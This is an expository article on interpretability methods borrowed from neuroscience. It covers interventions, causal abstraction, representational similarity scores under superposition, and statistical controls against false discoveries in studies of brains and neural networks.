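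Neuroscientists have begun to run the corresponding experiments in brains. In *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit*, researchers injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into four face patches in monkeys, one or two at a time. They then scanned the monkeys to see how activity changed in the remaining patches and in the amygdala, a deeper structure involved in emotion. Silencing each pair of patches takes a separate session with an animal, whereas a computer can run the experiment on thousands of pairs in a neural network overnight.

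### Algorithms that fit random networks

Some researchers want to show both that a network uses a feature and which algorithm it follows. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the standard framework, in which an algorithm describes a network if the two respond to interventions the same way.

In an example task, the input is four shapes, and the answer is "yes" if the first pair and the second pair both match or both don't. An obvious algorithm computes an intermediate value for whether each pair matches, then compares the two values. For circle, circle, square, star, the values are "match" and "mismatch", so the answer is "no". If we replace the first value with the one from an input whose first pair doesn't match, the answer should become "yes".

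To test whether a network works this way, a researcher looks for the part of its activity that corresponds to the first value, swaps that part between two inputs, and checks whether the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. Since the value may be spread over many neurons, the researcher first applies a reversible function $\phi$ to the activation vector, swaps some of the resulting numbers, and then applies $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back to neuron activations. Most work uses only linear functions for $\phi$, but the definition also allows nonlinear ones.

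Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activation vectors and that, for every possible answer, some activation vector makes the later layers produce it. Intuitively, a sufficiently complicated $\phi$ can identify the input from its activation vector and work out what the algorithm would do. Its inverse can then supply an activation vector that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. The algorithm's computation is then carried out by $\phi$, just as an unlimited probe does the recognising itself when it identifies lions from raw pixels.

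Sutter and colleagues show that this problem arises in practice. With nonlinear maps, networks with random weights scored over 80% on swaps in a pair-matching task. On the task with Mary and John, they reached 100% with randomly initialised language models, which had not been trained on any text. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

Whether a successful intervention is better evidence than a successful probe therefore depends on how much freedom the researcher had in choosing what to change. Restricting the map to linear functions prevents the trivial result, but it will also miss any features the network stores nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. They did find that simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect score as the language models trained. Comparing how complex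 a map must be on a trained network and on a random one may therefore add information to the score.

### Steering among overlapping features

With superposition, moving the activity along a feature's direction also changes the readings of every overlapping feature, even when the researcher has found exactly the right direction.

If only feature 3 is active in the earlier pentagon and a researcher adds feature 1 at the same strength, feature 2 has the strongest readout, even though it was neither in the input nor added. If the model then behaves as though feature 2 were present, the researcher may attribute that behavior to feature 1.

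Removing a direction has the same side effects. When only feature 2 is active, projecting out the direction of feature 1 changes the readouts even though feature 1 is absent, because the two directions overlap. The readout for feature 2 falls from 1 to 0.90, and the readout for feature 3 rises from 0.31 to 0.56. Subtracting the usual 0.31 leaves 0.25, so feature 3 appears to be weakly present.

Real layers have far more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4{,}096}$, or 0.016, so steering at strength 1 would shift most other readings too little to notice. At strength 10, the typical shift is 0.16, and with a million features, about 700 absent ones would rise above 0.5 by chance. Moderate steering is thus much easier to interpret than extreme steering. Features that often occur together or mean similar things may overlap more than random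 ones, so these figures are probably optimistic for the features a researcher would most want to tell apart.

Such side effects may explain why a model's answers got slightly worse when Ying and colleagues pushed its activity along their general truth direction, but the model may also not use that direction. To check, researchers could push equally hard along other directions that overlap with the rest of the activity to a similar degree, and see whether the answers get worse by the same amount.

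### Exact interventions and crude ones

Electrical stimulation in a monkey's brain excites many neurons at once, and researchers cannot repeat the same moment without it. Afraz and colleagues therefore had to compare many trials with and without stimulation to find a shift in the monkeys' choices. With a neural network, a researcher can process the same sentence twice, change a single number inside the network the second time, and attribute every difference in the output to that change.

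In healthy people, researchers can rarely do more than scan the brain and relate the patterns to behaviour, so a decoding study may be the best evidence available. Researchers with full access to a language model have much less reason to rely on decoding alone. For instance, they can test a probe for truth by swapping the activations' positions along the probe's direction between a true statement and a false one, then checking which statement the model labels true. If the model's answers do not change, backup routes may have compensated or the direction may be wrong, but researchers can quickly test both possibilities. Researchers outside the companies that build the models can do this only when the weights are public, which excludes the strongest models.

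## Similarity between representations

Decoders and interventions both require a researcher to name a property in advance. Researchers can avoid this by comparing two whole systems and checking whether both treat the same inputs as similar. Neuroscientists compare people with monkeys this way, and brains with artificial networks, while machine-learning researchers compare networks with one another. Even when every measurement is perfect, a high similarity score doesn't prove that two systems work alike, and a low score doesn't prove that they represent different things.

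### Tables of distances

To compare two systems using representational similarity analysis (RSA), a researcher first measures how much the activation vectors for every pair of inputs differ within each system. This gives one table per system, with a row and a column for every input. The researcher then correlates the entries of the two tables.

Suppose we record responses to a dog, a cat, a chair and a small lamp in three systems. The first has two neurons, which respond with (4, 1), (4, 2), (1, 4) and (2, 5). The second has three voxels, which respond with (1, 0, 3), (2, 0, 3), (3, 2, 0) and (3, 3, 1). The third is a single neuron that responds only to size, with 4 for the dog and the chair and 1 for the cat and the lamp. To measure the difference between two inputs, we subtract one response vector from the other, square each entry and add the squares. For the dog and the chair in the first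 system, this gives 3² + (−3)² = 18.

| Pair | Two neurons | Three voxels | Size neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Dog, chair | 18 | 17 | 0 |
| Dog, lamp | 20 | 17 | 9 |
| Cat, chair | 13 | 14 | 9 |
| Cat, lamp | 13 | 14 | 0 |
| Chair, lamp | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The first two columns have a correlation of 0.98, because both systems separate animals from household objects. The correlation between the first column and the third is −0.42, because the size neuron groups the dog with the chair.

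Each distance compares two responses within one system, so we never had to decide which neuron corresponds to which voxel. It also doesn't matter that one system has two measurements and another has three, because the tables share only their inputs.

### Ninety-two pictures in two species

This property allowed a new comparison between species. Researchers had studied object recognition in monkeys with electrodes and in people with scanners, but had never compared how the two species represent the same particular objects. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) made this comparison using 92 pictures of isolated objects. They point out that the neurons of two individuals cannot match exactly, because no two brains have the same number of neurons.

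Two monkeys saw each picture for about a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded from a total of 674 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, one at a time. Four people saw the same pictures in a scanner. For each person, the researchers used the 316 voxels in this region that had responded most strongly to pictures in separate runs. They measured dissimilarity as $1 - r$, where $r$ is the correlation between two patterns across neurons or voxels. The 92 pictures form 4,186 pairs, so each table had 4,186 different entries.

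The two tables had a correlation of 0.49, and shuffling the picture labels showed that a match this close would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. In both species, pictures of animate things produced different patterns from pictures of inanimate things, and faces and bodies formed smaller groups among the animate ones. The analysis did not use any of these categories as input.

The difference between animate and inanimate things could alone have produced the whole match, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues also correlated the tables within categories. The correlation was 0.51 among animate things, 0.20 among inanimate things and 0.66 among pictures of people. Among human faces it was −0.05, but there were only 12 faces, or 66 pairs. The categories were still present in the human data when the analysis left out the fusiform face area and a nearby area that responds more strongly to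 places.

This is good evidence that the region draws many of the same distinctions in monkeys and people. But the score alone reveals little about which distinctions two regions share, as a comparison within the human brain shows. In the inferior temporal cortex, pairs of pictures that mixed animate and inanimate things were 36 percentile points more dissimilar than other pairs. In the early visual cortex, the gap was between 2 and 7 points, depending on how many voxels the researchers included. Yet the tables for these two regions had a correlation of 0.38, not far below the 0.49 between species. Shape probably accounts for much of this correlation, since pictures with similar outlines would produce similar patterns in both regions.

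Later work linked the distances to behaviour. Mur, Meys and colleagues found that people tend to judge two objects as similar if they produce similar patterns in the inferior temporal cortex (*Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, 2013). These patterns explained the judgements better than patterns in the early visual cortex did.

### What the distances keep

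*Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) calls the full set of distances the representational geometry. If every neuron has independent noise of the same size, this geometry determines how well any two inputs can be told apart and how well a decoder with access to all the neurons can read any property of the inputs. It therefore describes a representation more completely than one decoder's accuracy does.

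The geometry does not show how information is spread over neurons. Suppose one neuron responds only to faces and another only to houses, giving the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both patterns by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now responds equally to both categories, and the first responds to them in opposite directions, but the squared distance between the patterns is still 2. A researcher recording from each neuron with an electrode would describe the two populations very differently, but RSA would treat them as identical, so it cannot determine whether a code is local or distributed.

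Noise also distorts the table, because a squared distance can't be negative. Two identical patterns will look different once each has its own noise. With 316 voxels and a noise variance of 1 in each, their squared distance will average 632 instead of zero. Adding the same amount to every pair would not change the correlation between tables, but inputs with noisier measurements will seem further from everything else. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen recommend measuring each difference twice, in separate halves of the data, and multiplying the results:

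$$(r_j - r_i)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(r_j' - r_i').$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the patterns for two inputs in one half, $r_i'$ and $r_j'$ are the patterns for the same inputs in the other half, and $\Sigma$ is the noise covariance. This is the squared separation from the earlier two-voxel examples, except that the noise in the two halves is independent and so cancels on average.

Artificial networks give exact distances, so researchers don't need this correction. Their main difficulty is deciding what a match between two exact tables means.

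### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe experiments in which they knew what each network computed. They trained a small network to give two yes-or-no answers about a list of ones and zeros. One answer depended on an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the inputs can compute, and the other on a hard, highly nonlinear feature. The network learned both and made no mistakes on new inputs.

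Both features had the same role in the last layer before the answers, since the network computes each answer as a weighted sum of that layer's activity. But the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in that activity, and the hard feature for only about 5%. Most neurons responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more to the easy one.

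Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare this network with networks trained on only one feature. RSA rated it as very similar to the networks that computed the easy feature and very different from those that computed the hard one. A researcher relying on these scores would conclude that the network ignores the hard feature, although half of its answers depend on that feature.

We can see why from the distances. Suppose for simplicity that the layer holds only these two features, and that they are independent. The squared distance between two inputs is then

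$$D = 10E + H,$$

where $E$ is 1 if the inputs differ in the easy feature and 0 if they don't, and $H$ is the same for the hard feature. The factor of 10 is the ratio of their variances. Over many pairs, $D$ has a correlation of $10/\sqrt{101} = 0.995$ with $E$ and $1/\sqrt{101} = 0.10$ with $H$. RSA thus exaggerates the imbalance. The easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one, but it explains a hundred times as much of the variation in the distance table.

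A researcher who already suspects which feature dominates can compare only pairs that agree on that easy feature. For these pairs, $E$ is always zero, so the distances depend only on the hard feature. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did something similar when they correlated their tables using only animate things.

### The same function with opposite scores

Part of the imbalance arises because networks usually learn simple features first, and features learned early end up with more of the variance. Training a network on the hard feature before the easy one narrowed the gap but did not close it. Features that were more common in the training data also took up more variance.

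The other cause is that a nonlinear feature can have several incompatible representations. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of exclusive-or, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. One network could subtract the output of a neuron that detects two active inputs from the output of a neuron that detects at least one. Another could add the outputs of a neuron that detects only the first input and a neuron that detects only the second.

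| Active inputs | Neurons in network 1 | Neurons in network 2 | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Yes |
| Second only | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Yes |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | No |

Four of the six pairs of inputs have a squared distance of 1 in both networks. The two "yes" inputs are 0 apart in network 1 and 2 apart in network 2, and the reverse is true of the two "no" inputs. The correlation between the two tables of distances is therefore −1, the lowest possible, although the networks give the same answer to every input. No formula could convert one representation into the other, because network 1 discards which input was on and network 2 discards whether both were on or neither.

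This helps explain the strangest result in the experiments. Networks trained on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on several easy tasks with the same inputs, even though the hard-task networks computed the same thing.

The result also affects how neuroscientists judge models of the brain. They often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's, treat this as the best any model could do, and attribute the activity it doesn't predict to noise. Lampinen and colleagues object that some of that activity may reflect features that both people use but represent in incompatible ways. A model could predict brain activity as well as another person's brain does and still lack those features.

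### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case of computation that leaves few traces in the patterns. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each step produces an encrypted result, which anyone with the key can decrypt to get what the ordinary calculation would have produced at that step. The system therefore computes systematically on features that are designed to be unreadable without the key.

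The factorial code described earlier does something similar on a small scale. Its patterns are all perpendicular, so every pair of different inputs is the same distance apart. These distances don't vary, so they can't be correlated with anything, even though a weighted sum can read every feature perfectly.

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption only to show that computation does not require a readable format, not to suggest that brains encrypt their activity. Such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they think similar limits may push learning systems towards simpler formats.

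Lampinen and colleagues also qualify the conclusion about their own networks. The easy feature does affect behaviour, and the network trained on two tasks resembles the one trained on the easy task because they share part of their computation, so the similarity is real but incomplete. They don't expect a better score to solve the problem. Other measures gave similar biases, and ignoring variance altogether would give irrelevant activity as much weight as the features. Interventions can confirm the role of a known feature, but they won't reveal one that nobody thought to test. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking which parts the known features fail to explain.

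Networks and brains often show similar representational geometry, but this convergence is hard to interpret. It may mean that learning pushes both towards the same solutions, or that the easiest features dominate every system. Lampinen and colleagues consider both explanations possible.

### How overlapping directions enter the score

In these experiments, a similarity score could be high even when a feature was missing. Superposition can also lower the score between two systems that share every feature. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this effect.

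They start from the earlier equation $y = Az$, where $A$ holds the features' directions and $z$ their strengths. They measure the similarity of two inputs, $i$ and $j$, by the dot product of their activation vectors:

$$y_i^{\top}y_j = (Az_i)^{\top}(Az_j) = z_i^{\top}A^{\top}A\,z_j = z_i^{\top}G\,z_j.$$

The matrix $G = A^{\top}A$ has a row and a column for each feature, and each entry is the dot product of the two corresponding feature directions, which measures how much they overlap. If the directions were perpendicular and had length 1, $G$ would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the similarity of two activation vectors would equal the similarity of their features. Under superposition, some off-diagonal entries cannot be zero.

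Now take two systems, $a$ and $b$, with the same features but different directions. Correlating their tables requires the average, over all pairs of inputs, of

$$(z_i^{\top}G_a z_j)(z_i^{\top}G_b z_j) = z_i^{\top}G_a\,(z_jz_j^{\top})\,G_b z_i.$$

Liu and colleagues assume that the features are uncorrelated, average zero and have equal variance, which we can set to 1. Averaging over many inputs $j$ then turns $z_jz_j^{\top}$ into a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it drops out. Averaging over $i$ removes the remaining feature strengths in the same way. What is left is the sum of the products of matching entries in $G_a$ and $G_b$, and the correlation becomes

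$$\text{score} \approx \frac{\sum_{p,q}(G_a)_{pq}(G_b)_{pq}}{\sqrt{\sum_{p,q}(G_a)_{pq}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{p,q}(G_b)_{pq}^2}}.$$

The score now depends only on how the two systems arrange their features' directions.

For the pentagon in the section on superposition, $G$ has a 1 for each feature with itself, 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features two places apart. Rotating the whole pentagon changes what each neuron responds to but leaves $G$ unchanged, so the score is 1. Now suppose a second network also arranges the features in a pentagon, but in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Features that were neighbours are now two places apart, and features that were two places apart are now neighbours. The five diagonal entries contribute 5 to the sum, and the other twenty contribute 20 × 0.31 × (−0.81), or −5. The score is therefore 0, even though both networks represent the same five features equally well.

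### A thousand features and a hundred neurons

For larger systems, Liu and colleagues calculate what happens if both sets of directions are random and independent. Suppose each entry of $A$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of $G$ is a sum of $m$ squares, one per neuron, so it is about $m$. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of $m$ products that are as often negative as positive, so its typical size is $\sqrt{m}$.

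The diagonal entries are nearly the same in both systems. The others are unrelated, so their products cancel in the top of the formula, but their squares still add up in the bottom. With $n$ features, this gives

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{n\,m^2}{n\,m^2 + n^2\,m} = \frac{m}{m+n},$$

which is close to $m/n$ when there are many more features than neurons.

With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, the diagonal contributes 1,000 × 100², or 10 million. The roughly one million other entries contribute 100 each, or 100 million in total. The score is 10/110, or about 0.09. The two systems represent exactly the same features, but a researcher would probably conclude from this score that they have almost nothing in common. Neither system has lost those features. If ten are active at once, compressed sensing needs on the order of $10 \times \ln(1{,}000/10)$, or 46 neurons, to recover them, and each system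 has about twice that many.

Other common scores have the same weakness. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), common in machine learning, subtracts each neuron's average and then compares the tables of dot products. Liu and colleagues show that linear CKA approaches the same value as RSA. Linear regression predicts each neuron in one system from a weighted sum of the neurons in the other. With random directions, it explains about $m/n$ of the variance, here 10%, for the same reason that a linear readout recovers so little of the features.

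Simulations with up to 64 active features closely matched these formulas. The scores also kept rising with the number of neurons, even after there were enough to recover every feature. Larger networks have been found to resemble each other more, which may be because they converge on the same features. The simulations offer another explanation, that larger networks may compress their features less.

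### Fewer shared features and a higher score

Compression can also reverse the ranking of pairs of systems by similarity, because it doesn't lower every score equally. Suppose each system has 1,000 features and each pair shares a fraction $u$ of them. Only the shared features contribute to the numerator, so for two systems of equal size the score becomes about $u\,m/(m+n)$. Two systems with 100 neurons and identical features then score 0.09, which is lower than the 0.12 for two systems with 300 neurons that share only half of their features.

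Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations where the overlap ranged from 70% to 100%. They kept one system at three times the approximate number of neurons needed for recovery and varied the other between one and three times that number. At every sparsity level they tested, some pairs with partial overlap scored higher than a more compressed pair with full overlap. A researcher who ranks models by their similarity to a brain area could therefore favour a large model with only some of the area's features over a small model with all of them.

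### Recovering the features first

If the arrangement of features causes the low score, recovering the features before comparing the systems should raise it. Liu and colleagues first tested this with networks trained to compress 1,024 known features and then recover them. The networks' raw activity became less similar as compression increased. They then predicted the second network's activity from the features recovered from the first. The prediction stayed nearly perfect until there were too few neurons for recovery. This was bound to happen if recovery worked, because the second network's activity is a weighted sum of the same features. More usefully, the test showed that trained networks, and not only random ones, can arrange the same features differently enough to lower the similarity of their raw activity.

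SAEs trained on the activity alone restored only part of the score, and even that required information no researcher would have about a real network. Liu and colleagues gave the SAEs the true number of features and the number active at once.

For real networks, Liu and colleagues used the image models DINO and CLIP. They trained SAEs on 40,000 photographs, tested them on another 10,000, and compared 630 pairs of layers in both directions, for 1,260 comparisons. Similarity was generally higher between the SAEs' latents than between raw activity, as the theory predicts. They also report higher similarity with latents for language models, but the experiments they describe in detail use image models.

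This is weaker evidence of superposition than it first appears. The two SAEs for each pair of layers were trained jointly, and part of the training objective was to rebuild each layer's activity from the other layer's latents, which is the kind of prediction that the test measures. The separate test photographs rule out memorisation, but a flexible nonlinear model trained for this purpose might beat a plain weighted sum even without superposition.

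Three of the same researchers, Longon, Klindt and Khosla, avoided this problem in an earlier study, *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), by training each SAE on one network alone. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and used a stricter score that matches individual units and averages the correlations of the matched pairs. Superposition lowers this score directly. If a neuron in one network mixes three features equally and its partner in the other responds to one of them, their correlation is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58.

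In toy networks that compressed 64 features into 16 or 32 neurons, replacing neurons with SAE latents raised the score sharply. With eight neurons, it lowered the score, perhaps because the two networks had kept different features. In ResNet-50, an image recogniser, latents improved the match in a late layer but worsened it in a middle one. In a vision transformer, another type of image recogniser, they improved the match in both layers.

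Longon and colleagues also used these networks to predict brain scans from four people who had each seen 10,000 photographs three times. For the person whose results appear in the main text, replacing neurons with latents improved voxel prediction by 13.9% for ResNet-50 and by 3.5% for the vision transformer. The other three showed similar patterns. The SAEs were trained without brain data, so this is a better test than one in which the training objective includes the comparison.

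Predictions of one SAE's latents from the other's were worse than predictions between the raw neurons, except in the largest toy network. This counts against the simplest interpretation, that both SAEs recovered the same features, because one set of latents should then have easily predicted the other. Longon and colleagues suspect that errors from the two SAEs add up. They also acknowledge that an SAE might improve a match by constructing new features instead of recovering the network's own. The improvement in brain prediction is real, but it doesn't show whether the SAE recovered features or constructed them.

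### Learned codes and unequal features

The score of $m/n$ applies when the two sets of directions are unrelated, which Liu and colleagues describe as the worst case. Networks with a similar design and training data may arrange their features in similar ways. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to end up opposite each other. Two networks that learned from the same data could therefore place their features in the same order around the pentagon, and then superposition would not lower the score.

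Longon and colleagues cite some evidence that individual neurons or voxels tend to respond more similarly across networks or people than they would if the same geometry were arbitrarily rotated. However, their toy networks arranged shared features differently when only the starting weights changed, so similar training does not guarantee a similar arrangement. They also note that nobody is certain that brains use superposition.

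The assumption of equal variance matters at least as much, since Lampinen and colleagues found a tenfold difference between two features with the same role. If feature $p$ has variance $c_p$, the same calculation gives a score of about

$$\frac{m}{m + n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_p c_p\right)^2}{\sum_p c_p^2}.$$

When all variances are equal, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is simply $n$. If ten of the 1,000 features instead have 100 times the variance of the others, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is only about 39. With 100 neurons, the score then rises from 0.09 to about 0.7, even though the directions are still random. The score would also be about 0.7 if the two systems shared only those ten features and each had 990 others of its own. Real networks are likely to have features with very unequal variances, so compression may lower their scores less than the simplest formula predicts, but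 the higher scores would then provide almost no information about most of the features.

Liu and colleagues say that RSA and similar scores are not flawed, but measure how similar the activity is rather than how similar the features are. Similarity of activity can also matter, because the arrangement of features can affect what a system does. In the original pentagon, features 1 and 3 together look like a weak feature 2 to a linear readout. In the reordered pentagon, features 1 and 3 are neighbours, and a linear readout would correctly find both. The score of 0 between these networks misleads anyone who wants to know whether they share features, but it reflects a real difference in which combinations each network confuses.

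### What a high or low score supports

A high similarity score is evidence that two systems share the distinctions that account for most of their variance on the inputs tested. It does not establish that they share weaker features or use the same algorithm. Researchers can get stronger evidence by choosing inputs that share the dominant features but differ in others, because a match that depends on a few strong features should then disappear.

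A low similarity score is evidence that the geometry of the activity differs between two systems. To conclude that one system lacks a feature, researchers need to look for it in each system separately. Under superposition, a failed linear probe would not be enough to show that the feature is absent. In an artificial network, researchers can also change the feature and compare the effects on behaviour.

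The correlation of 0.49 between monkeys and people therefore supports the view that both species separate animate from inanimate things, and the correlations within categories extend this to some finer distinctions. These correlations don't show that the two species make the distinctions in the same way. The lack of a correlation among human faces also doesn't show that monkeys and people use different features to tell faces apart. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest that each species may represent its own faces in a special way, but the comparison used only 66 pairs of faces, and the same facial features in a different arrangement could also produce no correlation.

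## False discoveries and the controls that expose them

A decoder, an intervention or a similarity score can give a convincing result even when the thing it appears to explain is absent. Such a result is a false discovery. Researchers expose one with a control comparison, in which they run the same analysis on a system, labels or data that they know to lack the thing and check whether the result still appears. Neuroscientists came to take such controls seriously after four embarrassing findings between 2009 and 2020. All four concerned brain imaging in general, including univariate analysis, so they aren't evidence against decoding in particular.

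### A dead salmon in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal at rest. A voxel counted as active if its p-value (the probability of a difference that large arising by chance) was below 0.001 and it belonged to a cluster of at least three such voxels. A cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity met these criteria, as did a smaller one in its spinal column.

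A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so noise alone should push about 130 of them past a threshold of 0.001. In the journal article that followed, Bennett and colleagues repeated the analysis with two standard corrections. One limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false positive among all the tests. The other limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results reported. Statisticians use "false discovery" narrowly, for a test that passes by chance. With either correction, no voxel registered as active, even at a permitted rate of 25% instead of the usual 5%.

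Every major software package already offered these corrections, yet between 25% and 40% of the studies in the five journals that Bennett and colleagues checked for 2008 hadn't used them. Practice has improved since. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* covered 388 studies and found a far smaller share of uncorrected results than the 41% reported in an earlier survey. The Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the salmon study with much of the improvement.

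### Selecting and testing on the same data

Also in 2009, Edward Vul and colleagues questioned a series of studies that had reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and measures of emotion or personality. They asked the researchers how they had calculated the correlations in 55 papers. More than half had selected the voxels whose correlation passed a threshold, then reported the average correlation of those same voxels.

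That average is bound to be high. With 20 volunteers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.68 to reach p < 0.001. If a researcher tests 10,000 voxels unrelated to personality, about ten will pass by luck, and the average size of their correlations will be above 0.68. Bennett and colleagues point out that this is a separate error from the one in the salmon study. Correcting for the number of tests keeps out most voxels that would pass by luck, but the measured correlations of the truly related voxels that pass will still be too large.

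The remedy is to select voxels with one part of the data and measure the effect in another. Decoding studies use cross-validation to fit the decoder's weights on one part and test them on another. This protection fails if the researchers use the labels of all the scans to choose voxels before splitting the data.

### Software defaults and seventy teams

In 2016, Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested brain-imaging software on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They ran about three million group analyses as though the people had been performing tasks, so any effect the software found was false. False effects should have appeared in at most 5% of analyses, but with some settings they appeared in up to 70%.

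The problem was in tests of cluster size. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains that treating each voxel as an independent test would be far too strict, because neighbouring voxels resemble each other. Many researchers instead look for clusters of voxels that all pass a first threshold, and test whether a cluster is larger than expected by chance. According to *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, the cluster tests failed only when the first threshold was low, and tests of the highest single voxel worked as intended. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster failure*, added that the results depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software converts the scans.

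Several groups recommended a first threshold of p = 0.001, but many researchers have not adopted it. In the survey of 388 studies, 53% of those with cluster tests used a looser threshold or didn't report one, compared with about 61% in an earlier survey.

In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues showed how much results can depend on the analyst. They gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making gambling decisions, along with nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of the teams reported a significant effect. The teams can't all have been right, but the comparison doesn't show which were wrong. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommended sharing code and complete statistical maps, and trying several defensible analyses.

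### Searching through 10,000 features

Anyone who searches an SAE for relevant latents faces the same multiple-comparisons problem as the dead salmon study. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 latents for a difference between positive and negative film reviews, and accepts any with p < 0.05. If none of them is related to sentiment, about 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 will pass by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability that none passes is $0.95^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{-223}$.

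Now suppose 100 of the latents are related to sentiment, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real relationship. The researcher would find 80 real relationships and 495 false ones (5% of the other 9,900), so about 86% of the findings would be false.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000005. The usual way to limit the false discovery rate is to sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest $k$ for which

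$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of tests and $q$ is the permitted rate. The researcher then keeps the $k$ smallest. The table shows what each approach would find on average in this example.

| Approach | Real latents found | False latents found |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80 | 495 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 18 | 2 |
| Bonferroni | 4 | 0.05 |

Both corrections miss most of the real latents, so a researcher who wants to keep them needs more data. More data is easy to get from a network, but with enough of it, tiny correlations also become significant. Given a million reviews, a latent whose activity correlates with sentiment at only 0.005 would pass even the Bonferroni threshold. The correlation would be real, but the latent would explain almost none of the variation in sentiment.

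### Fake latents for comparison

Latents are also correlated with one another, so one may appear to track sentiment only because it resembles another that does. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with a method called knockoffs. For every latent, a program generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents. The program doesn't use the labels, so the copy can't tell anyone more about sentiment than the real latents do. A classifier then receives the real latents and the copies together. If it gives latent $j$ the weight $\beta_j$ and its copy the weight $\tilde\beta_j$, the latent's score is

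$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

An irrelevant latent and its copy are interchangeable, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are flukes. The method chooses the lowest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews and an SAE for the language model Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents with $q$ set to 0.1, and the method selected 129. At most 11 latents can have had equally strong negative scores, because 12/129 is just under 10% and 13/129 is just over.

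The 10% limit holds on average over many repetitions and isn't guaranteed for these 129. It also holds only if the copies have the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, but SAE latents are often exactly zero and typically never negative. The paper's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal is too strong, because a latent can also fail when its signal is weak or another latent duplicates it.

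Even a perfect correction would show only that a latent is associated with sentiment, not that the network had learned anything about sentiment.

### Film reviews in a random network

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran a neural-network version of the salmon experiment. They gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing from text, and recorded its activity for 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged each layer's activity over each sentence, found the main directions along which it varied, and correlated the activity along each direction with the review's sentiment. Some correlations passed p < 0.05. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

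Méloux and colleagues left out the correction for multiple tests on purpose, and they expect that it would remove the correlations. But a probe can still succeed for reasons other than luck, so they recommend comparing its score with scores from random networks instead of with guessing. For $B$ random networks, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

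Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p-value just below 0.05, and 100 can reach 0.0099.

In a test with 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of a trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks.

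They also probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of named places, this time randomising the layers but keeping the trained word vectors. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the final layers of the trained network explained clearly more than the random layers did. So the trained layers contribute something, but much less than they would appear to if compared only with guessing.

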